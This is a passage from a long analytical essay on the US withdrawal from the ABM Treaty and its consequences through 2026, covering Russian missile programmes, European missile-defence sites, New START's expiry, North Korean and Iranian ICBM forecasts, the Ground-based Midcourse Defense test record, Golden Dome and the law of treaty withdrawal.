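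The Moscow Treaty did not replace START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. Arms control experts disliked these missiles because they make a tempting target. If a country keeps 100 missiles in silos with ten warheads on each, an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses 200 and may destroy nearly 1,000. If each missile carried one warhead, the same attack would destroy at most 100. A government with many warheads on a few missiles therefore has a reason to fire them early in a crisis. George H. W. Bush had called them the most destabilising strategic weapons, but George W. Bush's spokesman said that the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

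Russia soon used its new freedom to keep its heaviest missile, the ten-warhead SS-18. On 9 August 2002 Nikolai Solovtsov, the commander of its missile forces, said that Russia could keep the SS-18 in two units and was considering a third, according to Interfax's *Russia to keep Satan heavy missiles on combat duty*. A month later, Cole (2002) reported in *Strategic Weapons* that Russia had dropped its plan to retire the SS-18 by 2007 and meant to keep it until 2016. He counted 144 of the missiles, which could carry 1,440 warheads, about two-thirds of the 2,200 that the Moscow Treaty allowed.

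Russia might have kept its SS-18 missiles even if the ABM Treaty had survived. Russian politicians had long complained that START II was unfair because Russia had more warheads than the United States on the land-based multiple-warhead missiles it banned. To match American numbers under START II, Russia would have needed to build many expensive single-warhead missiles. Keeping the SS-18 saved money and also made it easier to overwhelm a missile defence.

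There is some evidence that the withdrawal mattered. Sokov's *The Nuclear Debate of Summer 2000* describes how the Russian military downgraded its land-based missile forces, traditionally the most important of its nuclear forces, in 2000 and partly reversed this in 2002. In November 2001 the Carnegie Endowment had warned that Russia might respond to an American exit by keeping missiles with multiple warheads and a larger arsenal than it would otherwise have had. Russia did keep the multiple warheads, but its arsenal continued to shrink, which fits the forecast of Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, that the withdrawal would not cause an arms race with Russia.

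### Poland, the Czech Republic and Iran

Relations worsened in the following years. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 despite Russia's objections, and in 2004 seven more former communist countries joined NATO, including the three Baltic states that had been part of the Soviet Union. In early 2007 the United States asked Poland to host ten interceptors and the Czech Republic to host the radar that would guide them.

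American officials said the system was meant to stop missiles from Iran, which they thought might have an ICBM by 2015. The location suited this because the shortest route from Iran to the eastern United States crosses northern Europe. In a speech in Munich in February 2007, Putin replied that none of the so-called problem countries had a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. He also ridiculed the idea that North Korea would fire at the United States across western Europe, but Washington's concern in Europe was missiles from Iran.

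Ten interceptors could not stop an attack by hundreds of Russian missiles. American officials added that the interceptors could not catch even one, because Russian ICBMs would fly north over the Arctic and the interceptors would have to chase them from behind. The American physicists George Lewis and Theodore Postol disputed this, calculating that interceptors in Poland might reach missiles fired from western Russia. Russian officers were more concerned that the United States might later add more, since it was no longer bound by any limit and only its own word would stop it.

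In June 2007, at a summit in Heiligendamm, Germany, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States share a Soviet-built early-warning radar that Russia rented at Gabala in Azerbaijan, just north of Iran, instead of the United States building one in the Czech Republic. Interceptors could go in Turkey or Iraq, or on ships. Like his proposal of 2000, this relied on geography to limit what the defence could do, because the Gabala radar faced south and could detect Iranian launches but not Russian ones. He also argued that the radar would detect Iran's first test of a long-range missile, and that the United States could build its defence in the several years countries usually need to get from a first test to deployment. American analysts had also argued in the 1990s over whether to date a threat from the first test or from deployment.

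The next month, at the Bush family's house in Maine, Putin added a new radar in southern Russia to the offer. Bush welcomed cooperation but would not give up the Polish and Czech sites. American officials said the Gabala radar could add to the system but not replace the Czech radar, because it was an early-warning radar and could not track a warhead precisely enough to guide an interceptor. They also did not want to wait for an Iranian test before starting to build.

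The two governments came closest to a compromise that October. Robert Gates, who had reviewed the missile forecasts in 1996 and was now defence secretary, suggested that the United States could build the sites but not activate them until it had definitive proof of an Iranian threat, such as missile tests. He also raised the possibility of a Russian presence at the sites. This would have let Russia check the American justification, which the 2001 notice had not done. But Russian officials complained that the written offer was weaker than the one Gates had described, and the Poles and Czechs disliked the idea of Russian officers on their soil.

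Poland signed its agreement to host the interceptors in August 2008, days after Russia's war with Georgia. In return, it had asked for American Patriot missiles to strengthen its air defences. The Patriots would have been of little use against Iran, whose missiles could not then reach Poland. The Polish government evidently valued the site partly as protection against Russia, whatever Washington's reasons were. In November Dmitry Medvedev, who had succeeded Putin as president, threatened to put short-range missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

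Barack Obama cancelled both sites in September 2009. His administration explained that Iran was developing short- and medium-range missiles faster than expected and ICBMs more slowly. It planned to use smaller interceptors instead, first on ships and later on land in Romania and Poland. This is some evidence that the United States did base its plans on Iran, since it changed the system when its estimate of Iran changed. But the new plan's final phase, due around 2020, included an interceptor that might be able to hit an ICBM, and Russian officials focused on this interceptor.

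### The 2010 statement and the search for guarantees

On 8 April 2010 Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which replaced START I and the Moscow Treaty. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In the preamble the two governments recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and accepted that existing defences did not undermine either side's deterrent. The treaty restricted missile defence only by banning the conversion of ICBM or submarine missile launchers to hold interceptors, and of interceptor launchers to hold those missiles.

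Russia added a unilateral statement the same day, saying that the treaty could last only if the United States did not increase its missile defences in quantity or quality. Russia included any increase in American defences that threatened its strategic nuclear forces among the "extraordinary events" that would justify withdrawal. Like Gerard Smith's statement of May 1972, this warned the other party without binding it.

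The United States answered in its own statement that its defences were not meant to affect the strategic balance with Russia and that it would continue to improve them against limited attacks. When the Senate approved New START that December, it attached its understanding that the treaty did not limit American missile defence beyond the ban on converting launchers.

Medvedev tried cooperation again in November 2010, proposing that NATO and Russia divide Europe into sectors, with Russia destroying any missile that crossed its sector on the way to a NATO country. NATO governments would not rely on Russia to defend their territory, so they preferred two separate systems that shared data. Moscow then asked for a legally binding guarantee that the American system would not be aimed at its missiles, with technical limits to make it verifiable. Washington offered only a political assurance. Limits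 on the speed, number and location of interceptors would have restored part of the ABM Treaty and given Russia a say in defences against Iran, and the Senate would almost certainly have rejected them.

In November 2011 Medvedev announced a new early-warning radar in Kaliningrad and said Russia's missiles would get better means of penetrating defences. He also said that Russia might leave New START, though it never did so on this ground. After Washington cancelled the final phase of the European plan in March 2013, Russian officials said they did not regard this as a concession and still wanted a legal guarantee. By then they objected more to the absence of any limit than to a particular interceptor.

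### After the Iran nuclear deal

Obama said in Prague in April 2009 that if the Iranian threat were eliminated, "the driving force for missile defense construction in Europe will be removed". On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia and four other powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov immediately reminded Washington of Obama's words. Construction went ahead, and the Romanian site opened in May 2016. Putin said the nuclear threat from Iran had gone while the system remained, and Russian officials took the continued construction as proof that Iran had been a pretext.

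The United States and NATO replied that the agreement restricted Iran's nuclear work but not its missiles. Iran tested a new medium-range missile that October, and many of the agreement's limits were due to lapse after ten or fifteen years. A defence that took a decade to plan and build could not sensibly depend on an agreement that might end sooner. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

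This answers the charge that the Iranian threat was a pretext, but not all of Russia's complaint. Without nuclear warheads, Iranian missiles were a much smaller danger than the one Obama had described in 2009, but the United States did not scale back the system. It had also made commitments to Poland and Romania, which wanted American forces on their territory because of Russia, especially after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The site in Poland was ready in 2024. Russia also objected that the launchers at both sites were of a type that American warships used to fire cruise missiles. The United States said that the land version could not fire them.

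### The weapons of March 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin used his annual address to parliament to present six new weapons, with videos. He said that Russia's response to American missile defence, "apart from protests and warnings", had been to work on new weapons ever since the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*. RFE/RL reported him saying that Russia had warned the West of this in 2004. He complained that nobody had listened then and added, "Listen to us now," according to the Gulf Times.

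The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* describes five of the six weapons. In *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, Cooper adds the sixth, a laser whose purpose Putin did not specify. The table below shows how the other five could evade a missile defence and why Russia might have wanted them anyway.

| Weapon | How it could evade a missile defence | Other reasons to build it |
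|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Carries many warheads and could approach over the South Pole | Replaces the ageing SS-18 |
| Avangard, a glide vehicle launched by an ICBM | Flies lower than an ordinary warhead and changes course | Few, since ordinary warheads already reach undefended targets |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and could approach from any direction | Few |
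| Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone | Travels under water | A further means of retaliation; attacks on ports |
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | Manoeuvres at high speed | Attacks on ships and bases in a regional war |

Aleksandr Golts, a military analyst in Moscow, told RFE/RL (2018) that there was little verifiable information behind the claims. Some of them have since proved true. Avangard entered service at the end of 2019, and Russia has used Kinzhal in Ukraine, where Ukrainian crews say they have shot some down with Patriot missiles. Putin announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. According to earlier reports, Sarmat was expected by 2019, but it did not make its first full test flight until April 2022. Another Sarmat apparently exploded at its test site in 2024.

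Brookings, an American research institute, noted in 2018 that New START would limit Sarmat but not four of the others. Russia later agreed that the treaty also covered Avangard, because it is launched on an ICBM. Poseidon and Burevestnik remained outside the treaty.

### Did the withdrawal cause the new weapons?

Putin said that the withdrawal had forced Russia to modernise its arsenal. A Pentagon spokeswoman answered that the weapons had long been in development and that American missile defence had never been about Russia. Dodge (2020) argues more broadly against the idea that American defences drive Russian weapons. The essay, *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, was written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute that favours missile defence.

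Dodge begins with the ABM Treaty's record. Supporters expected that limiting defences would remove the reason to build more missiles, but the Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 nuclear weapons in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s. When the United States announced its withdrawal, critics predicted a foreign policy disaster and the end of arms control. Putin instead said that Russia was safe, and he signed the Moscow Treaty five months later. Dodge argues that Moscow took up the complaint about missile defence later, when it became politically useful.

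The record on warhead numbers supports Dodge. Russia's strategic warheads fell after 2002, and the two governments signed another treaty in 2010. The build-up expected from McNamara's reasoning did not happen. However, the stockpile totals for the 1970s and 1980s include thousands of battlefield and other short-range weapons that the ABM Treaty did not concern. Russia was also too poor in 2002 to start a race, so its restraint then is weak evidence of what it would do with more money, which it had a few years later when oil prices rose. Dodge wrote two years after Putin's speech but does not discuss the weapons he presented, which are the strongest evidence against her view.

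Of these weapons, Sarmat is the easiest to explain without the withdrawal. The newest SS-18s had entered service between 1988 and 1992, and Solovtsov expected them to last until about 2014 to 2016. Russia was going to have to replace or retire them, although without a ban on multiple warheads it was free to replace them with another heavy missile. Kinzhal is useful in wars that have nothing to do with US homeland missile defense.

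The withdrawal cannot have been the original cause of Avangard, because Soviet engineers started work on such a glide vehicle in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The ABM Treaty was then in force, but Reagan's officials were reinterpreting it, and confidence that the limits would last seems to have mattered as much as the limits themselves. In 2004, two years after the treaty ended, Putin said that Russia would have manoeuvring weapons of this kind, and Russia resumed or expanded the work.

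Burevestnik and Poseidon are hard to explain without some fear of American defences. They are slow, expensive and, in Burevestnik's case, dangerous to test, and Russia's ordinary missiles could already destroy the United States. The few dozen interceptors the United States built could not have stopped a Russian attack. But weapons take 10 to 20 years to develop, so Russian planners had to consider what defences the United States might have by then, with no treaty to limit them. The Bush administration had reasoned the same way about North Korea and Iran in 2001.

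Russia had other motives too. Coalson and Schreck (2018) note in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* that Putin was speaking in an election year; the vote was 17 days away. New weapons brought prestige and contracts, and gave Russia something to trade in a later negotiation. Blaming the United States also made an expensive programme easier to defend at home and abroad.

The withdrawal was probably one of several causes of Russia's new strategic weapons. Russia would have built Sarmat or something like it, and probably Kinzhal, even if the treaty had stayed in force. It would have had a weaker case for funding Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon if a treaty had limited American defences to 100 interceptors, though Avangard has Soviet origins, so Russia might have continued a similar project anyway. The records of Russia's weapons programmes from 2002 to 2010, which could settle the question,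 are secret.

### New START expires

Putin suspended Russia's part in New START in February 2023. He said that Russia could not allow American inspectors at its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine, but that it would keep to the treaty's limits. He did not cite the ground that Russia had reserved in 2010. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, and warned that American plans for interceptors in space could undo the arrangement. By then Donald Trump had ordered work on the much larger shield called Golden Dome.

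New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their arsenals for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) on the expiry, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia was ready to take "military-technical measures" against new threats but remained open to talks.

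The United States cited a third country, China, as a reason for letting New START lapse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control had to include China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile". Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026. He also cited Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. China had more than 600 warheads, up from about 200 in 2020, while the United States and Russia had roughly 4,000 each. Russian officials replied that if the limits covered China, they should also cover Britain and France. Semenov had made a version of this demand in 1972.

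The day after New START expired, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russian and American negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed that arms talks needed to start soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that he also ruled out an informal extension of the treaty's limits, which Axios had said was under discussion. But the two countries' militaries agreed to resume high-level contacts, which had been suspended since 2021.

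Six months later there were still no talks. A source told the Moscow newspaper Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, roughly "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). On 28 September Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and technical (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

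Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement, but noted that Xi had not repeated China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

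## 2002 to 2026: whether the threat came and what the United States built

When the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, no hostile small state had an ICBM, but American officials were acting on forecasts that one soon would. North Korea tested its first in July 2017. Iran and Iraq, the other two countries in the forecasts of the 1990s, have never tested one.

### North Korea

American analysts had expected the Taepodong-2 to fly in 1999, but North Korea did not launch it until July 2006, and it failed within about a minute. For most of that time North Korea kept its pledge not to test long-range missiles. A later version put a small satellite into orbit in December 2012, but North Korea apparently never turned the rocket into a weapon.

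The missiles that met the forecast were newer designs. North Korea fired the Hwasong-14 twice in July 2017 and the larger Hwasong-15 that November. It fired them almost straight up, and they came down in the sea near Japan. Outside analysts used the heights they reached to estimate how far they could have flown on a normal path. The first launch suggested that the Hwasong-14 could reach Alaska, and the November launch suggested that the Hwasong-15 could reach any American city if its warhead was light enough. These tests did not show whether a warhead would survive the longer re-entry of a normal flight.

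American intelligence agencies consider the threat real. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told the House intelligence committee that North Korea's ICBMs "can already reach US soil" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency's chart of missile threats, *Golden Dome for America* (2025), puts North Korea's ICBMs at ten or fewer in 2025 and 50 in 2035. Army Recognition's *US Intelligence Warns North Korea Could Field 50 ICBMs* reports more than 17 launchers, so North Korea may have more launchers than missiles.

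North Korea has also built solid-fuel missiles such as the Hwasong-18, which crews can fire at short notice because they do not have to fill the tanks first. In October 2025 it displayed another solid-fuel ICBM, which Lieutenant General Adams told the House Armed Services Committee was probably meant to challenge American missile defences. If he is right, North Korea now designs its missiles partly to defeat the defence that the United States built against it.

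### Iran

Iran put its first satellite into orbit in 2009, and a rocket that can launch a satellite has much of what an ICBM needs. According to The Daily Beast, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early 2026 that the country had deliberately kept the range of its missiles to 2,000 kilometres. That is enough to reach Israel but only about a fifth of the distance to Washington.

American estimates of when Iran might have an ICBM have moved later as the dates approached. The 2015 date that analysts gave in 1999 was still in use in 2007, when the United States wanted to put interceptors in Poland. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Iran could produce a "militarily viable" ICBM by 2035 if it decided to. The agency's chart nevertheless shows Iran with 60 ICBMs in 2035, more than North Korea. Because Iran may not have decided to build any, the figure is a forecast of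 what could happen, and some intelligence analysts objected to that kind of forecast in 1999.

In February 2026 President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon reach" the United States. Three people familiar with the intelligence told Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) of Reuters that it did not support his claim. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s claim on Iranian missile development said unsupported by US intelligence* reports that one of the three thought an operational Iranian ICBM was up to eight years away, even with Chinese or North Korean help.

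Within weeks the United States was at war with Iran and bombing its missile factories. Gabbard repeated the 2035 date in March and said that analysts would revise it once they knew what the strikes had done. Daily Sabah's *Iran 'retains significant missile capacity' contrary to Trump claims* summarises a New York Times report that American intelligence in May estimated Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missile stockpile. Attacking missiles on the ground is another way to counter a third-party threat, and the ABM Treaty never restricted it.

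### The forecasts against events

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No new country will have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada before 2010 | 1995 | Correct |
| North Korea could inflict major destruction within about five years of deciding to | 1998 | First ICBM test 19 years later; nobody outside knows when it decided |
| Iran could demonstrate an ICBM within five years of deciding to | 1998 | No ICBM and no known decision |
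| North Korea will most likely have an ICBM by 2015 | 1999 | Two years early; correct if the 2012 satellite launch counts |
| Iran will probably have an ICBM by 2015 | 1999 | Wrong |
| Iraq will possibly have an ICBM by 2015 | 1999 | It did not; the United States overthrew its government in 2003 |
| Hostile small states are "hardly likely ever" to have strategic missiles (Putin) | 2001 | Wrong about North Korea |

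The 1995 estimate, which Republicans in Congress attacked as complacent, predicted the dates most accurately. The 1999 estimate for North Korea was also good: it was off by only two years over an 18-year span. Bush was right and Putin was wrong about whether a hostile small state would ever have such a missile.

The forecasts were a weaker reason to hurry. Bush cited "a number of states" in his notice, but only one of the states he had in mind has tested an ICBM in the 25 years since, and that test came more than 15 years after the notice. If the United States had waited for the failed launch of 2006 before starting work, it would still have had 11 years before the test. Nobody could have known this in 2001, and the Rumsfeld Commission had said that there might be little warning. The 1999 list also left out Pakistan, whose long-range missile work might lead to an ICBM able to reach the United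 States, according to Gabbard.

### Armed groups

The 2001 notice also cited "non-state entities", but no armed group has obtained an ICBM. Gabbard said that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State were weaker than at their peaks, and that such groups had turned towards propaganda and inspiring individuals already living in the West. She did not mention any group with a long-range missile.

The closest case is the Houthi movement, which holds Yemen's capital and receives weapons from Iran. Since late 2023 it has fired ballistic missiles at Israel, well over 1,500 kilometres away. Lieutenant General Collins, the director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told senators that American and Israeli defences had stopped dozens of them. This partly bears out the Bush administration's suggestion that a hostile government might arm a group with missiles. But the Houthis run something close to a state,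 and they would need a missile with about five times the range to reach the American mainland.

### Building first and testing later

Work on the missile silos at Fort Greely began in June 2002, within days of the treaty's end. In December Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004, and on 22 July 2004 crews lowered the first one into its silo. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, reports that the Pentagon met the deadline by exempting the programme from its usual rule that a weapon must fly successfully before the government buys it, using designs that existed only as prototypes, and shortening the engineering work. Most of the interceptors went into their silos before any interceptor of the same design had hit a target in a test.

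The system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, is designed to hit a warhead while it coasts through space. Satellites and radars detect the launch and follow the missile. An interceptor then carries a kill vehicle, about 1.4 metres long, into space. The kill vehicle uses an infrared sensor to search for the warhead and steers into its path. It carries no explosive because the collision alone is enough to destroy the warhead.

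The United States has 44 of these interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely and four at Vandenberg in California. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* gave that total for 2021, and the American Physical Society gave it again in 2025. Each interceptor costs about $70 million. The Society expects the whole programme to cost around $90 billion, or roughly $2 billion per interceptor now in place. The programme's expected cost is more than three times the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for Clinton's system, which would have had more than twice as many interceptors, although the two figures cover different periods and use different years' prices.

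Much of the money has gone to repairs. The Missile Defense Agency made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle in about 15 years, and in 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the last, a redesign whose cost had tripled. Its successor, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles. The Pentagon expects to pay $18 billion for 31 interceptors, 21 to deploy and ten to test, and wants the first in service in 2028. But in 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that the Missile Defense Agency had not dealt with significant risks, and that its simulations did not fully represent how the interceptor would be used.

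### The test record

The American Physical Society counted 20 attempts since 1999 to hit a target with this system, of which 11 succeeded. Three of the successes came in the five tests before Bush gave notice, so the system has succeeded in eight of 15 attempts since then. In two tests during the winter of 2004 to 2005, just after the first interceptors went into service, the interceptor failed to launch. All three attempts between 2010 and 2013 missed. The next four, from 2014 to 2023, hit.

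The tests were easier than an attack would be in several ways:

- In every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.
- Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM.
- No test has involved more than one attacking missile, and only one involved two interceptors fired at the same target.
- When a target released decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and programmers had told the kill vehicle beforehand what difference to look for.

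The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, concluded in its fiscal year 2025 review, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the system has shown it can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures. The homeland system carried out no live interceptions that year. A new radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an ICBM, and the system simulated the rest of the engagement.

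DOT&E also explains why it cannot assess the defence more fully. Adversaries develop missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops targets that imitate them. The agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate new features when tests that resembled a real battle would be more informative. In 2024 it stopped funding a computer simulation of the whole defence, which DOT&E considers necessary for a full assessment of how well the defence works.

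The physicists are more pessimistic. They accept that the system might stop one missile, or a few with simple decoys, but expect it to perform poorly in battle and to keep doing so for 15 years. The two judgements differ less than they seem to, because DOT&E reports how the system has done in tests, while the physicists estimate how it would do against an enemy trying to defeat it.

### Ten missiles against 44 interceptors

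The test record allows a rough estimate of the protection, assuming that each interceptor hits its target 55% of the time, as in the 20 tests, that interceptors fail independently, and that the defender spreads them evenly over everything that might be a warhead.

| Attack | Interceptors fired | Warheads that land on average | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile | 5 | 0.02 | 98% |
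| Ten missiles | 44 | 0.3 | 72% |
| Ten missiles, each with one decoy that the defender cannot tell from a warhead | 44 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 50 missiles, North Korea's projected force in 2035 | 65 | 19 | almost none |

The last row adds the 21 planned interceptors and assumes that they perform like the old ones, which underrates a design with several kill vehicles. The other rows are probably too generous. The American Physical Society points out that firing more interceptors does not help if they all share a design flaw or all mistake the same decoy for the warhead. The table also leaves out the possibility of a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, which could blind the radars and infrared sensors.

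Against North Korea's present force, the United States has a fair chance of stopping every missile if North Korea uses no good decoys, and a poor chance if it uses even one per missile. The defence may still have some value, because a North Korean leader could not be sure that a single missile would get through, and an American president might feel less pressure to strike first. That would be enough to support the administration's 2001 argument about freedom of action. But Bush had also promised effective defences, and one missile that gets through could kill as many as a million people.

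### What the exit made possible

Since leaving the treaty, the United States has never deployed as many as the 100 interceptors against long-range missiles that the treaty allowed, and it plans a total of only 65. The treaty would have prohibited these interceptors because of their location and the size of the area they defend. Clinton's draft protocol would have removed that obstacle. If Russia and the Senate had accepted the protocol, the United States could have built most of what now stands at Fort Greely without leaving the treaty.

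But neither had accepted it. Withdrawal also allowed some things that Clinton's draft would still have banned, including a large floating radar that helps to pick out warheads. The most important thing it allowed was a test in November 2020, when a Navy ship north-east of Hawaii destroyed an ICBM-range target with an SM-3 IIA, an interceptor designed for shorter-range missiles. The conditions were highly favourable, and the GAO listed several problems the Navy would have to solve before it could rely on ships to defend the country.

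American interceptors have done best in war against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not forbid defending against. Patriot batteries, ships and a land-based system called THAAD have all engaged Iranian missiles since 2024, and Collins described the 2024 attacks on Israel as the most demanding in history. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* argues that these successes are not evidence that a shield against ICBMs would work. An ICBM's warhead arrives much faster, and during the 20 to 30 minutes it coasts through space, a light decoy travels exactly as it does. The organisation has long opposed national missile defence, but this physics is not in dispute.

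The forecast was therefore mostly right about North Korea, but leaving the treaty has brought only partial protection against it. The main obstacles since 2002 have been engineering and money, which withdrawal could not remove. A defender of the decision can fairly answer that the United States can now choose how to respond as the North Korean force grows, without a Russian veto.

### From a limited defence to Golden Dome

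For years American officials repeatedly said the system was not aimed at Russia or China. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited", which US law had used since 1999 to describe the attack the system should stop. Donald Trump's first administration proposed adding ships and THAAD batteries to the defence of American territory. Joe Biden's administration dropped the idea from its 2022 review and concentrated on Fort Greely. The programme's scope changed with the administration, and no treaty limited it.

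Chinese planners could not know which policy would last. By 2019 the Navy was planning to have 60 ships able to carry interceptors like the SM-3 IIA. James Miller, a former Pentagon policy chief, warned that year that China and Russia had to expect the United States to have many hundreds of interceptors available for national defence by 2025 to 2030, and that China's arsenal would grow substantially as a result. China had about 20 ICBMs able to reach the United States in 2000 and 400 ICBMs by 2025, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency. China also had other reasons to expand its arsenal, including more money, wider ambitions and fear of American precision weapons, and nobody outside its government can say how much missile defence contributed.

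On 27 January 2025, a week into his second term, Trump signed an order for an "Iron Dome for America", which he later renamed Golden Dome. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* describes the order as calling for protection against every kind of missile attack, by major powers such as China and Russia as well as by states like North Korea. The Pentagon spoke of stopping "aerial attacks from any foe". Since the treaty ended, the official reason for national missile defence had thus widened from third-party threats to threats from any country.

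Supporters can argue that the threat changed first. Gabbard told Congress that the number of missiles able to strike the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Small states would account for very little of the increase. The Defense Intelligence Agency projects that Russia and China will each have 5,000 cruise missiles, and that North Korea and Iran will together have 110 of about 1,200 ICBMs.

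Golden Dome's most ambitious element is a fleet of orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes, and a satellite in low orbit is over any one country for only a small part of each day, so the defender needs many satellites to keep one within range. The American Physical Society calculated that stopping a single Hwasong-15 would take at least 400 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 4,000. For the Hwasong-18, whose solid fuel burns faster, the figures are 1,600 and 16,000.

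Interceptors in orbit pass over Russia and China as well as North Korea, so a fleet able to stop ten North Korean missiles could also stop some of the missiles Russia or China had left after an American first strike. Interceptors based near North Korea, as Putin proposed in 2000, would not have had this problem.

Trump said in May 2025 that the Golden Dome missile shield would cost $175 billion and take three years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised the figure to $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system with the capabilities in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space-based interceptors accounting for more than half of that, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The office said such a system could not fully counter a large Russian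 or Chinese attack, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Guetlein replied that the office had not priced the system he was building. The office had described its design as illustrative because the Pentagon had not published one.

The first stage of Guetlein's programme looks much smaller than what the order called for. In September 2026 he said that this stage, due by 2028, would deter a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders, or an attack by a rogue nation. A second stage with newer technology would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be largely the existing system at Fort Greely, with some Patriot and THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington and the military's nuclear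 command. The 2001 mission of defending against small states remains part of a programme announced for a much larger purpose, although Russia or China would be better able than North Korea to carry out a decapitation strike.

Congress provided about $25 billion for Golden Dome in 2025 (Senator Merkley's office, *CBO Tells Merkley*), and by August 2026 the Pentagon had committed 90% of the programme's funding (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). In November Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing on money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The administration has asked for another $17 billion or $18 billion, and Guetlein has warned that the programme would probably end without more funding (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*).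 Democrats, who doubt the need for the programme, take control of Congress in January 2027. Guetlein has also said that he will not go ahead with space-based interceptors unless he can get them at an acceptable price.

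## 2001 to 2026: the law, and other treaty exits that cited outsiders

The accuracy of the missile forecasts is relevant to whether leaving the ABM Treaty was wise, but it does not determine whether the exit was lawful. Under Article XV, the United States had to decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter had jeopardized its supreme interests. It also had to give six months' notice and a statement of those events, and it did both. Lawyers disagree about how much the rest of the clause required and who could judge whether the United States had met it.

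### The notice and the words of the clause

*What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, a 2012 paper by the legal scholar Daniel Joyner, examines the almost identical exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Joyner reads the words "if it decides" as letting the departing state judge whether every condition in the clause is met, including whether the events were extraordinary and whether they concerned the treaty's subject. On this reading, other governments may criticise the state's conclusions but cannot overrule them. Joyner found nothing in the negotiating record against this reading, and several other scholars share it.

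Joyner accepted one limit, that states must perform their treaties in good faith. This rule is set down in Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codified much of treaty law. He took it to mean that a departing government must give its reason sincerely, not as a pretext. Cohn's earlier article, *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* (1989), quotes the jurist Egon Schwelb to similar effect. Schwelb agreed that each party interprets the clause for itself, but he did not believe that the parties had meant to give one another an "unfettered right" to leave.

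According to Penney, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators in 1963 that a country could not leave the test ban on a whim, or over an unrelated matter, and still claim to be acting legally. In a 2007 paper on the NPT, which Joyner quotes, the US government conceded that the treaty gave nobody the power to stop a withdrawal whose reasons were "frivolous or improper". The two statements are compatible, because a government can break the good-faith rule and still leave.

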